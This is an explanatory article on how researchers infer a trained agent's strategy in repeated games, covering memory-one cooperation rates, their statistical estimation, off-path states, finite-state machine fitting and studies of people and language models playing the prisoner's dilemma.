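# Inferring a trained agent's strategy from its play in repeated games

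## What does it mean to say that a trained agent plays a strategy?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation around 1950 and had colleagues play it many times in a row. The players did not always defect. According to Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak's *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (2018), John Nash objected that Flood and Dresher had really tested a different game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players can react to earlier moves.

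Computer scientists and economists now train software agents to play repeated games, and they often describe these agents with names that game theorists gave to hand-written rules, such as "tit-for-tat" and "always defect". Such a description covers both the moves the agent made and the moves it would have made if its partner had behaved differently.

### Why repetition can make cooperation worthwhile

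In a common version of the game, each player earns 3 points when both cooperate and 1 point when both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, since it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

Now suppose that after every round another one follows with probability w, so that a game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, as in Malik's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020). Suppose also that the partner plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. A player who always cooperates can expect 3/(1 − w) points in total. A player who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w) in expectation. Cooperation earns more whenever w is above 1/2. At w = 0.9,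 where games last ten rounds on average, the expected totals are 30 for cooperating and 14 for defecting.

The calculation depends entirely on how the partner responds. Against a partner that cooperated no matter what, constant defection would earn 50 points over the same ten rounds. Theory also doesn't settle which behaviour to expect from a trained agent, so finding out what the agent learned requires examining it. A classic result, the folk theorem, allows a very wide range of average payoffs in equilibrium if players are patient enough and each gets at least the mutual-defection payoff.

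### Policy, strategy and play

An agent's policy, strategy and play are different things. The policy is the trained object, which turns what the agent observes into action probabilities. The strategy is the complete rule that the policy implements. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, define it as a map from every finite history of the game to a probability of cooperating next. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are more than a million possible histories after ten rounds, and a strategy specifies a probability for each. The play is the one history that the agent and its partner produced.

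Much of the research deals with memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. A memory-one strategy has five parameters: p0, the probability of cooperating in the first round, and pCC, pCD, pDC and pDD, the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent's own move comes first in these labels, so pCD is the probability that the agent cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected.

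How much of this an analyst can read directly depends on the kind of policy. The easiest case is a value table. In Q-learning, a widely studied form of reinforcement learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run payoff from taking action a in state s. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, trained agents of this type. With a memory of one round, the table has four rows (CC, CD, DC, DD) and two columns (C and D), and after each round the agent updates a single cell:

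new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [payoff + δ × highest Q in the next state]

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one round shifts the estimate, and δ is the discount factor, which sets how much future payoffs count. During training, the agent also tries random actions, less and less often. Its rule can still change from one round to the next, so it makes little sense to assign it a strategy yet. Kasberger and colleagues stopped training when neither agent had changed its preferred action in any state for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. They then had the agents play 1,000 more rounds without learning.

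The agent's strategy is to take the higher-valued action in each row. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) derives the values for each of the sixteen deterministic rules that such a table can express, assuming that the partner plays the same rule. One of these rules is grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and defects from then on. With the payoffs above and a discount factor of 0.9, the paper's formulas give 30 for cooperating after CC and 14 for defecting. After any other outcome, cooperating is worth 9 and defecting 10. An agent with this table cooperates after CC and defects otherwise, so it plays grim trigger.

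However, the four rows do not include an opening move. Kasberger and colleagues often found agents whose tables had the same preferred actions as grim trigger but whose final phase began in a state other than CC. Such an agent defects from the start and never stops, because it could return to CC only by cooperating, which its table never prescribes outside CC. The researchers sensibly counted these agents as always defecting.

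Recurrent neural networks are harder to interpret than tabular agents. Koul, Fern and Greydanus explain in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) that such a network has a hidden state, a long list of continuous numbers that it updates at every step and uses to choose its action. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) includes both kinds of agent in one repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its tabular agents observe either that the game is starting or which of the four possible outcomes the last round had, so five probabilities describe them fully. Its recurrent agents take in the whole history, in one design through a hidden state of 128 numbers, none of which is labelled with a situation such as "after CD".

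Researchers can approximate a recurrent policy with a finite-state machine, a small set of internal states with rules for moving between them. For example, *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents methods for building a machine whose decisions match the network's as closely as possible on sampled training runs. The machine describes the network's behaviour but doesn't establish how the network produces it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the agent acts like the machine but "is not internally behaving that way."

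A language model has no table of cooperation probabilities to inspect either, and its move depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on its weights. But an experimenter can ask it for its move in situations that have not come up. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, described the game in neutral terms, with options labelled L and R. They asked each model 50 times for an opening move and 50 times for a move after each of the four possible last rounds. The shares of cooperative answers estimate all five cooperation probabilities. These estimates apply to a prompt that mentions one past round, and a model that sees a longer history could respond differently.

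### The named strategies

The table below lists the strategies that come up most often. The values for semi-grim are approximate.

| Strategy | Opening move | pCC | pCD | pDC | pDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (AllC) | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect (AllD) | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift (WSLS) | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
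| Semi-grim | varies | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Win-stay-lose-shift gets its name because the agent repeats its last move if it earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. It therefore cooperates only after both players made the same move. Semi-grim comes from research on people. Backhaus and Breitmoser reanalysed almost 145,000 decisions from 12 laboratory experiments and found average cooperation rates roughly in line with the last row. After exactly one player defects, a semi-grim player is about equally likely to cooperate whichever player it was.

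Grim trigger responds to a single defection by defecting forever, but it can still be written as a memory-one rule. The agent cooperates only after CC, and once it has defected, it never gets back to CC. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) therefore writes the rule as (C, D, D, D). The equivalence breaks down if players make mistakes. If both cooperate by accident after DD, the memory-one version resumes cooperation, while a player that remembered the original defection would keep defecting.

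Some differences between rows have no effect on behaviour. Backhaus and Breitmoser list "always cooperate" in their table with zeros for pDC and pDD, and note that this is equivalent to the usual row of ones. An agent that never defects never reaches DC or DD, so it never uses those two entries.

### How different strategies produce the same moves

Observed play generally leaves part of an agent's strategy untested. A situation is on-path if it arises in the observed play and off-path if it does not. The agent's moves are evidence only about what it does on-path.

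If an agent's partner cooperates in every round, the agent will also cooperate in every round under AllC, tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay-lose-shift, because all four rules open with C and cooperate after CC. The resulting record is evidence about the opening move and pCC, but pCD, pDC and pDD remain off-path, and each of them could be 0 or 1. Eight deterministic memory-one rules therefore fit the record perfectly, as do countless rules with intermediate probabilities or longer memories. Observing more rounds with this partner would not eliminate any of the eight.

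The four named rules begin to play differently once the partner defects. In the next table, the partner defects in rounds 2 and 4.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's move | C | D | C | D | C |
| AllC | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |

The partner's defection in round 2 takes the agent to CD, and in round 3 only AllC still cooperates. The partner cooperates again in round 3, so tit-for-tat can be identified in round 4, when it cooperates while grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift continue to defect. To tell those two apart, the partner has to defect again while the agent is defecting. It does so in round 4, and in round 5 win-stay-lose-shift goes back to C while grim trigger keeps defecting.

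The partner's second defection is essential. If the partner had cooperated from round 3 onwards, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift would both have defected for the rest of the game, since both defect after DC. If it had defected in every round from round 2 onwards, tit-for-tat and grim trigger would have looked the same. Only a partner that mixes cooperation and defection can separate all four strategies. A single pass like this is enough only when agents follow their rules without error. If they randomise or make mistakes, the observer needs to see each state many times.

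Which strategy a cooperating agent plays matters as soon as it meets a different partner. Over ten rounds against a partner that always defects, AllC earns nothing and gives the partner 50 points. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger lose only the first round and finish with 9 points to the partner's 14. Win-stay-lose-shift returns to cooperation after each DD, so the partner exploits it every second round, and it finishes with 5 points to the partner's 30. That partner averages 3 points per round, the same as it would have earned by cooperating, but in each pair of rounds it gets 5 points first and 1 point second. Usui and Ueda's condition for two learners to settle on win-stay-lose-shift would therefore require a discount factor above 1, so it cannot hold with these payoffs.

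Mistakes change the ranking. Suppose two agents with the same rule are cooperating and one defects by accident. Two AllC agents keep cooperating. Two tit-for-tat agents take turns defecting, averaging 2.5 points each per round instead of 3, until another mistake breaks the pattern. Two grim trigger agents defect from then on and earn 1 point each per round. Two win-stay-lose-shift agents both defect once and then return to cooperating. Hilbe and colleagues describe win-stay-lose-shift as the only memory-one rule that sustains mutual cooperation, retaliates against defection and corrects errors. They also call inferring people's strategies from their actions "notoriously difficult".

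The same ambiguity occurs with language models. Pal and colleagues had five models, all since superseded, play one another and themselves in games that the prompt described as lasting at least ten rounds. Every model cooperated in every round, so their play did not distinguish them, but their answers to separate questions about what they would do next did. GPT-4o's answers matched grim trigger, which defects in every round after a partner's defection. Claude Sonnet 4 chose to defect only after a round in which it had cooperated and its partner had defected, so it would punish a defection for one round and then cooperate again. Llama 3.3 70B, asked what it would do right after its partner had defected on it, chose to cooperate 13 times out of 50.

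## How are conditional cooperation rates estimated, and how much play do they need?

An analyst who has only a record of an agent's moves usually starts by calculating its conditional cooperation rates. Each rate is the share of rounds following a particular outcome in which the agent cooperated. The rates after CC, CD, DC and DD estimate the four probabilities of a memory-one strategy. Heller and Tubul (2023), in *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, described each of 1,734 laboratory subjects with these four rates and the share of games the subject opened by cooperating. The same calculation works for a software agent, but judging how reliable the rates are is harder.

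### From moves to rates

The analyst labels every round after the first with the outcome of the round before it, counts the rounds under each label, counts the cooperations among them, and divides. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, give a 20-round example. The agent plays Extort-2, a memory-one rule designed to earn more than its partner, and the partner alternates between C and D. The agent opens with C, C, D and the partner with C, D, C. Round 2 therefore follows CC, and the agent cooperates in it, while round 3 follows CD, and the agent defects. The full record gives these counts:

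| Previous round | Rounds | Cooperations | Estimated rate | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| CD | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| DC | 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| DD | 4 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The counts add up to 19 because no round comes before the first. Each game provides only one observation of the opening move, so estimating p0 takes many games, however long each one is.

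If the agent really follows a memory-one strategy, these rates are also the maximum-likelihood estimates, meaning the values that make the observed moves most probable. Suppose a state comes up n times and the agent cooperates k times. If p is its probability of cooperating in that state, the probability of those moves is

p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The probability of the agent's whole record, given its partner's moves, is the product of four such terms and one for the opening move. Each p appears in only one term, so the analyst can maximise the terms separately. Setting the derivative of a term's logarithm to zero gives k/p = (n − k)/(1 − p), so p = k/n. *Learning the Markov order of paths in a network* (2020) uses the same kind of ratio to estimate transition probabilities for paths through a network.

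The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. It is √(p(1 − p)/n), with the estimated rate in place of the unknown p. For the CD row it is √(0.2 × 0.8/5), or about 0.18. The true value of 0.5 is less than two standard errors from the estimate of 0.2, so a gap this size is not unusual with five observations.

### How many rounds are enough?

The amount of play needed depends mainly on how often each state comes up, which depends heavily on the partner. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) gives the formula for a strategy with errors. If the error rate is ε, an intended probability p of cooperating becomes (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). An agent that plays tit-for-tat but makes the wrong move 5% of the time therefore cooperates with probabilities 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05 after CC, CD, DC and DD.

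The next table compares 200 rounds against two partners that ignore the agent's moves. One chooses C or D with equal probability, and the other defects in 2% of rounds.

| State | Expected visits, 50% defection | Standard error | Expected visits, 2% defection | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 50 | 0.03 | 182 | 0.02 |
| CD | 50 | 0.03 | 4 | 0.11 |
| DC | 50 | 0.03 | 13 | 0.06 |
| DD | 50 | 0.03 | 0.3 | none |

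With the second partner, about four rounds follow a defection, nearly all of them after CD. About three in four such matches never reach DD. The analyst would need about 2,700 rounds with this partner to reduce the standard error for CD to 0.03. Intermediate probabilities need even more data. An agent that cooperates 30% of the time after CD has to visit that state about 230 times to reach the same standard error.

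The formula is also unreliable when counts are small. An agent whose true cooperation rate is 0.05 will defect in all four of four observed rounds about 81% of the time. The estimate and its standard error are then both 0, which suggests more certainty than four observations can provide. An agent that cooperated half the time would produce the same four defections about 6% of the time.

Small counts can also create false differences between agents. Backhaus and Breitmoser note that researchers often estimate an individual's rate in some states from about four observations. They simulated 100 people who each tossed a fair coin four times, then grouped the people by their share of heads. Although all the coins were identical, every run produced at least three groups, with one near 50% heads and the others near 15% and 85%. An analyst who trained 100 copies of an agent and sorted them by their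 cooperation rates after CD could find false "types" in the same way.

Knight and colleagues avoided the problem by running enough play to get good estimates. In a tournament of 19 strategies, they ran each match for 2,000 rounds and repeated it 60 times. Software agents can easily play this much, and some need far less. If a Q-learning agent has stopped learning and always takes the higher-valued action in its table, a single visit to a state shows what it does there.

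### States that never come up

Longer play helps only if it reaches the missing states. Even a partner that randomises can't guarantee this, because the agent's own moves determine half of each state. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (Wang and Lin, 2019) considers partners that sometimes cooperate and sometimes defect in every state. Against any of these partners, the rule (1, 1, 1, 0) earns the same long-run payoffs as AllC, and grim trigger earns the same as AllD. The two rules in each pair differ in only one state, and that state stops coming up.

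An analyst who needs a number for an empty state has several options, and each brings in an assumption.

For a state the agent never reached, Knight and colleagues substitute its overall cooperation rate. This assumes that the agent would behave there roughly as it does elsewhere, but a conditional strategy changes its behavior with the state. If a tit-for-tat agent meets a partner that always cooperates, its overall rate is 1, so its estimated strategy is AllC. Extort-2 cooperates with the same partner in 75% of rounds, so the method assigns it a cooperation rate of 0.75 after DD, where its true probability is 0.

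Another option is to start with a prior, a belief about the rate that the analyst updates with the counts. A common prior treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives an estimate of (k + 1)/(n + 2). Four defections in four rounds then give an estimate of 0.17 instead of 0. For an empty state, the estimate of 0.5 comes entirely from the prior. The 95% interval, from 0.025 to 0.975, is more informative because it shows that the analyst knows almost nothing about the state.

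Knight and colleagues suggest measuring strategies in an environment noisy enough to reach every state, so that each state yields real observations. If the experimenter flips a share ε of the agent's moves at random, the observed rates mix the agent's choices with the flips. Inverting the formula from Baek and colleagues recovers the agent's intended probability of cooperating as (observed rate − ε)/(1 − 2ε). This assumes that the agent would follow the same strategy without the noise. An agent trained without errors may respond to them erratically, and one trained with errors may have learned to forgive them. If the agent plays grim trigger, many short games will reveal more than one long game, because a single disturbance ends its cooperation for the rest of the game.

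The last option is to query the policy directly, by reading the table, feeding a network an artificial observation or, as Pal and colleagues did, asking a language model what it would do. This assumes that the answer matches what the agent would do if it reached the state in play. A table entry for a state that the agent rarely visited may be left over from early training. With a recurrent network, the experimenter also has to choose which history to feed it, because many histories end in CD and the network may treat them differently.

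Economists have had similar problems asking people for their strategies. In the experiments that Heller and Tubul review, subjects played normally, then wrote down a strategy for a computer to play for them. Heller and Tubul report that this procedure has a "non-negligible impact" on behaviour. Backhaus and Breitmoser argue that it favours simple rules, and that it changes the incentives because one choice fixes hundreds of later moves.

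### Is one round of memory enough?

Counting by the previous round produces four cooperation rates for any agent, even one whose choices also depend on earlier rounds. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. Its replies to a defection look random when sorted by the last round alone, because it sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, but sorting them by the last two rounds shows that they are perfectly regular.

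To check whether one round of memory is enough, the analyst fits a memory-two strategy to the same rounds and compares the fits. Two rounds have 16 possible outcomes, so the memory-two model has 16 probabilities where memory-one has four. It always fits at least as well, because it includes every memory-one strategy as a special case. The analyst therefore uses the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the difference between the two maximised log-likelihoods, to judge whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. If one round of memory is enough and the data are plentiful, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 12 degrees of freedom, one for each extra probability. It then exceeds 21 only about 5% of the time.

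Information criteria use the same statistic with a different threshold. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty of 2 per parameter, so memory two scores better when the statistic is above 24. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) uses a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of observations, about 5.3 for 200 rounds, which raises the threshold to about 64. *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models* (2014), which applies these tools to human navigation, notes that the two criteria frequently agree. When they don't, the choice depends partly on the purpose. With enough data, AIC selects the same model as cross-validation, which scores models on data left out of the fitting, while BIC approximates a Bayesian comparison of the models.

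If the tit-for-two-tats agent errs 5% of the time and plays 200 rounds against the 50/50 partner, the statistic averages more than 75, and all three tests favour the memory-two model. Against the partner that defects in 2% of rounds, most matches of this length contain no two defections in a row. The agent then looks like an unconditional cooperator with occasional errors, and the tests will favour the memory-one model. A pass for the memory-one model is therefore weak evidence unless the partner's play was varied enough to expose a longer memory. The standard threshold is also too strict if some of the 16 states never come up, because the larger model then has fewer than 12 usable extra parameters.

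Analysts can reduce the data requirement by testing for strategies with a more limited kind of memory. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) studies strategies that depend only on the partner's last n moves. With n = 2, these strategies have four cooperation probabilities, or three if only the number of cooperations matters, not the order. Neither model contains every memory-one strategy, so the likelihood-ratio test doesn't apply, but analysts can still use AIC and BIC to compare either one with the memory-one model.

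Memory-one strategies are a reasonable first approximation of how people play. Heller and Tubul found that the round before last had a systematic but relatively small effect. They also cite an experiment in which 91% of subjects chose memory-one strategies even though longer versions of grim trigger and tit-for-tat were available. One cannot assume the same of trained agents, especially recurrent networks.

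### Why the rates may not carry over to another partner

Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that if one player remembers only the last round, the other player's longer memory has no effect on the average payoffs. Some memory-one strategy would have produced the same averages.

The proof averages the agent's behavior over older histories. Suppose the partner's move depends only on the last round. After CD, the partner's next move is then independent of the older history, even if the agent's is not. The chance of each next outcome therefore depends only on the agent's average probability of cooperating after CD. This average weights each older history by how often it occurs before CD in this match. Replacing the agent's full strategy with the four averages, one for each last-round outcome, leaves the frequency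 of every outcome and both players' payoffs unchanged.

The counting method estimates those averages, so the four rates are meaningful even if the agent isn't memory-one. But the weights depend on the histories that occur in the match, and a different partner produces different histories. Press and Dyson point out that the longer-memory player would have to play or simulate the game to find its short-memory equivalent.

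Tit-for-two-tats shows how much this can matter. Against the 50/50 partner, and without errors, its long-run rates are (1, 2/3, 1, 0). A memory-one agent with those probabilities would also cooperate in 75% of rounds against this partner, but the two agents play differently against a partner that alternates between C and D. Tit-for-two-tats never sees two defections in a row, so it always cooperates and averages 1.5 points per round to the partner's 4, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The memory-one agent defects after a third of the partner's defections, so it averages 1.83 points and the partner 3.5.

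The discrepancy can be larger for agents that adjust gradually. *Reactive Learning Strategies for Iterated Games* (McAvoy and Nowak, 2019) analyses players that update their probability of cooperating each round in response to the partner's moves. For example, an agent might move its probability a tenth of the way towards 1 after each cooperation by the partner and a tenth of the way towards 0 after each defection. Against the 50/50 partner, it cooperates after CD 47% of the time. Against a partner that cooperates in 90% of rounds, the figure is 81%. The agent follows the same rule in both matches, but the second partner cooperates more often, so the agent's probability of cooperating is usually higher before each defection. McAvoy and Nowak pair each linear rule of this kind with a memory-one strategy and prove that the payoffs possible against the gradual rule always lie within the range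 possible against the paired strategy.

*Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (2019) provides evidence that optimised strategies with longer memory can outperform memory-one strategies when a player faces several opponents. For the analyst, it is safer to estimate the rates separately for each partner, as Knight and colleagues did, and to pool them only if they are consistent across partners.

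Glynatsi and colleagues extended the averaging argument to partners that respond only to the other player's moves, as tit-for-tat does. Against such a partner, any strategy earns the same payoffs as some strategy that depends only on the player's own past moves. So we can't tell from an agent's score against tit-for-tat whether the agent responds to its partner's moves.

### When cooperation takes many actions

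Everything so far assumes each move is already labelled C or D. In many environments used to train agents, players walk around a grid and collect things, and no single action is "cooperate". So someone has to decide which stretches of behaviour count as cooperation before sorting them.

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem early on in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They wanted to train agents that match how cooperative another player has been, so they needed a measure of cooperation in three games. In Coins, two players collect coins of two colours on a five-by-five grid. Any coin earns its collector 1 point, but if it is the other player's colour, that player loses 2 points. The researchers counted taking the other player's coins as defection and gave recent defections more weight. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone clears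 waste from a river, they counted the actions that removed waste. Harvest, in which overpicking stops apples from growing back, had no obvious measure, so they used the number of other apples near each one picked, capped at three.

Eccles and colleagues also tried to learn the measure from data, using a "niceness network" that estimates how much an action raises or lowers the other player's expected future reward. In Coins, the network largely reproduced the hand-written rule, with an average score of −0.35 for taking the other player's coin and almost exactly zero for anything else. It also gave negative scores to steps towards those coins, which the hand-written rule ignores. An analyst who used the network's scores would therefore date some defections earlier.

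An earlier method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, classifies each action as cooperative or defecting, with no degrees in between. It trains one policy to maximise the players' joint reward and another to maximise individual reward, then simulates future play to classify each action, which requires a usable model of the environment. It achieved near-perfect cooperation in Coins, better than the agents of Eccles and colleagues, who argue that it would still struggle in a game like Cleanup. The best joint outcome there has some players cleaning while others eat apples, so eating can be part of a cooperative plan or a way to free-ride, and there may be no unique cooperative policy to compare it with.

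These choices affect the estimated rates. Suppose an analyst divides a 500-step game of Coins into 50 windows of ten steps. The agent takes a single coin in 25 of the windows, its own colour in 13 and its partner's in 12, and takes nothing in the rest. If every window without a theft counts as cooperation, the agent's cooperation rate is 76%. If the analyst drops the empty windows, the rate is 52%. Window length also affects the results. If an agent needs 15 steps to reach a coin, its response to a defection may come two windows later, and a memory-one count would miss it. With windows of 50 steps, the response would often fall in the same window as the defection, and the count would miss it again.

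## When is a finite-state machine the better description?

Conditional cooperation rates measure how often an agent cooperates after each outcome of the last round or two. Some agents respond to something that this short window misses, such as a defection long ago or the number of rounds played so far. A finite-state machine can often describe such an agent with only a few states.

### How a machine plays

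Each state of the machine has a fixed action, C or D, and after every round the partner's move determines the next state. Computer scientists call this a Moore machine. The three machines below all start in state 1.

| Machine | State | Action | Next state if partner cooperates | Next state if partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | C | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | D | 1 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | C | 1 | 2 |
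| | 2 | D | 2 | 2 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1 | C | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | C | 1 | 3 |
| | 3 | D | 1 | 3 |

Tit-for-tat's state depends only on the partner's last move. Grim trigger also has one cooperating state and one defecting state, but it never leaves the defecting state. Tit-for-two-tats has a second cooperating state, which it enters after the partner defects once. A finite-state machine describes this strategy with three states, while a memory-two description uses 16 probabilities.

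If agents never make mistakes, machines with one or two states produce no strategies that memory-one rules don't. Engle-Warnick and Slonim (2006), in *Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions*, counted 26 distinct strategies among machines of this size. There are 32 deterministic memory-one rules, counting the opening move, but four of them are equivalent to AllC and four to AllD, which leaves the same 26 strategies. The sets match because the agent's own last move always shows which state it was in.

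### What changes when agents make mistakes

An agent that errs can make a move that doesn't match its state. Suppose the partner defects once, in round 2, and the agent cooperates by accident in round 4, marked with an asterisk:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's move | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| Memory-one rule (1, 0, 0, 0) | C | C | D | C* | C | C |
| Grim trigger machine | C | C | D | C* | D | D |

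In round 5 the memory-one rule responds to CC, while the machine is still in state 2.

The difference grows over a long game. Suppose the agent errs 5% of the time and the partner cooperates in every round after its one defection. The memory-one rule then cooperates 95% of the time after its own cooperation and 5% of the time after its own defection, so in the long run it cooperates in half of all rounds. The machine cooperates in only 5% of them. A longer window would narrow the gap but never close it, because enough accidental cooperation in a row will always push the original defection out of the window.

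The machine's transitions also don't depend on its own moves. If it defects by accident in state 1, it stays there and cooperates in the next round, whereas the memory-one rule starts defecting. To represent a grim trigger that reacts to a defection by either player, the analyst must make the transitions depend on both players' moves.

Finite-state machines suit agents that follow definite rules. A semi-grim player, which cooperates about 30% of the time after CD, is easier to describe with cooperation rates. To describe it with a deterministic machine, an analyst would have to treat those cooperations as errors or add states to explain them.

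### Why the best fit isn't enough

A memory-n strategy gives a move for each of the 4^n possible histories of n rounds, so there are 2^(4^n) deterministic strategies. There are 16 for memory one (32 with the opening move), 65,536 for memory two and 2^64, or about 18 billion billion, for memory three. A computer that checked a billion strategies per second would need almost 600 years to check the memory-three set. The number of machines also grows quickly with the number of states. Engle-Warnick and Slonim's set grows from 26 strategies to 1,054 when they allow a third state. With five states, there are more than 300 million ways to choose the actions and transitions, although many of them produce duplicate strategies.

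Beyond the smallest cases, analysts have to search for a good machine instead of trying them all. The search needs a penalty for complexity, because a large enough machine can fit anything. A machine with ten states, one per round, can reproduce any ten-round record by moving to the next state whatever the partner does. It would fit perfectly but reveal nothing about how the agent responds to its partner. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for each state from the number of moves the machine gets right. Finding the smallest machine that reproduces a record is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast for every record, so in practice analysts often accept a good machine that may not be the best one.

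### Fitting machines to recorded play

In *Learning to Trust*, Warnick and Slonim applied an early method to laboratory data, building a minimal machine for every game they observed. Engle-Warnick and Slonim later looked for a few machines that could account for many games at once.

The subjects played a repeated trust game. In each round, the first player could keep $0.40 or send it to the second player. If the first player kept it, both ended the round with $0.40. If the first player sent it, the second player could share the proceeds, leaving both with $0.60, or keep $1.20 and leave the first player with nothing. Each subject played 20 games in which each round was followed by another with probability 0.8, then 20 games of exactly five rounds.

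The researchers began with every machine of up to two states and added a few larger ones, which stopped cooperating at a set round or punished for a set number of rounds. This gave 18 candidates for the first player and 32 for the second. A machine fitted a game only if it would have made every one of the subject's moves. For each number n, they found the n machines that together fitted the most games. They accepted a larger set only if each extra machine raised the total by at least 5% of all games, a threshold they chose by simulation. This penalized the number of machines, and the choice of candidates limited the number of states. Finally, they checked the result on sessions with different subjects and switched to a smaller set if any machine fell below the threshold there.

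In the open-ended games, a single machine described the first players. It sent money until the second player kept it, then never sent any again. This version of grim trigger fitted 72% of the games used for the search and 67% of the games held back. For second players, the method found three machines. The most common one shared until the first player sent nothing, kept the money for one round, and then went back to sharing.

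The five-round games show why finite-state machines can be worth the extra effort. Four of the six machines found there stopped cooperating at a fixed round, such as the fourth. A memory-one strategy can't express that plan because it depends only on the previous round, and rounds 2, 3 and 4 can all follow mutual cooperation. Checking the machines on new subjects also mattered, since only three of the six that the search first produced for the second players passed.

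Even a machine that passes this check can contain guesswork. Second players opened by keeping the money in 11% of the open-ended games. First players usually sent nothing afterwards, so Engle-Warnick and Slonim estimated that they could observe what these second players did next in only 3% of games. They concluded that some machine had to open this way but that its later behaviour was unclear.

The exact-match rule also works only for short games. An agent that errs in 5% of rounds has a 77% chance of playing five rounds without a mistake, but less than a 1% chance of playing 100 without one. For longer games the analyst has to allow for errors, as economists do in the strategy frequency estimation method (SFEM), which estimates what share of a population plays each strategy on a list.

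### What people infer from the same records

In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, Cusson and Engle-Warnick (2013) asked 46 people to infer strategies from records of play. Each participant saw nine records of ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and drew the finite-state machine, with at most five states, that seemed most likely to have produced one player's moves. Participants earned $2 for each round their machine predicted correctly in one randomly chosen record, plus $5 if it exactly matched another participant's machine.

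They did well with unconditional strategies. Forty of them drew AllC when the player always cooperated, and 39 drew AllD when the player always defected. Half identified tit-for-tat.

One of the ambiguous records leaves open whether the player was responding to its partner. The partner first defected in round 4, and the player cooperated for four rounds and then defected for the rest of the game. Grim trigger fits these moves, but so does a machine that counts to four and then defects whatever the partner does. Twenty-three people drew grim trigger and four drew the counting machine. Those who drew grim trigger may have tended to see retaliation, preferred the simpler machine (grim trigger takes two states and the counting machine five), or tried to win the bonus by guessing what others would draw.

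When people drew a machine outside the researchers' list of standard strategies, it was usually larger than necessary. These machines averaged between 2.7 and 4 states, depending on the record, although one or two states were enough for most records. The largest came from a record in which every plausible standard strategy failed to match one move. Thirty-three people drew a non-standard machine for that record, and many had probably added states to explain what was meant to be an error. But machines generated at random averaged 3.4 states, so the sizes alone are weak evidence that people prefer complex machines. In eight of the nine records, the non-standard machines also answered cooperation with cooperation more often than they answered defection with defection. Someone who reads an agent's moves by eye could likewise mistake an error for a rule and see reciprocity that isn't there.

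### Rules that rarely come into play

Treating unexplained moves as errors can also hide a real rule that the agent seldom uses. Romero and Rosokha (2017), in *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, found many such rules by having people write out their strategies. Participants built them from "if this, then that" rules, where the "if" part could cover any number of past rounds. When several rules applied, the longest one determined the move. After a practice phase in which participants could edit or override their rules, the rules ran automatically for 30 games, each with a 95% chance of continuing after every round.

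The analysis covered the 82 participants who passed a comprehension quiz. Of these, 74 had at least one rule that depended on three or more past rounds, and about a quarter of all moves came from rules longer than one round. Forty participants had a rule to defect after two or more rounds of mutual cooperation, perhaps to test whether the partner would punish them. The interface may have encouraged participants to write long rules, although they cooperated about as much as people who chose their moves directly.

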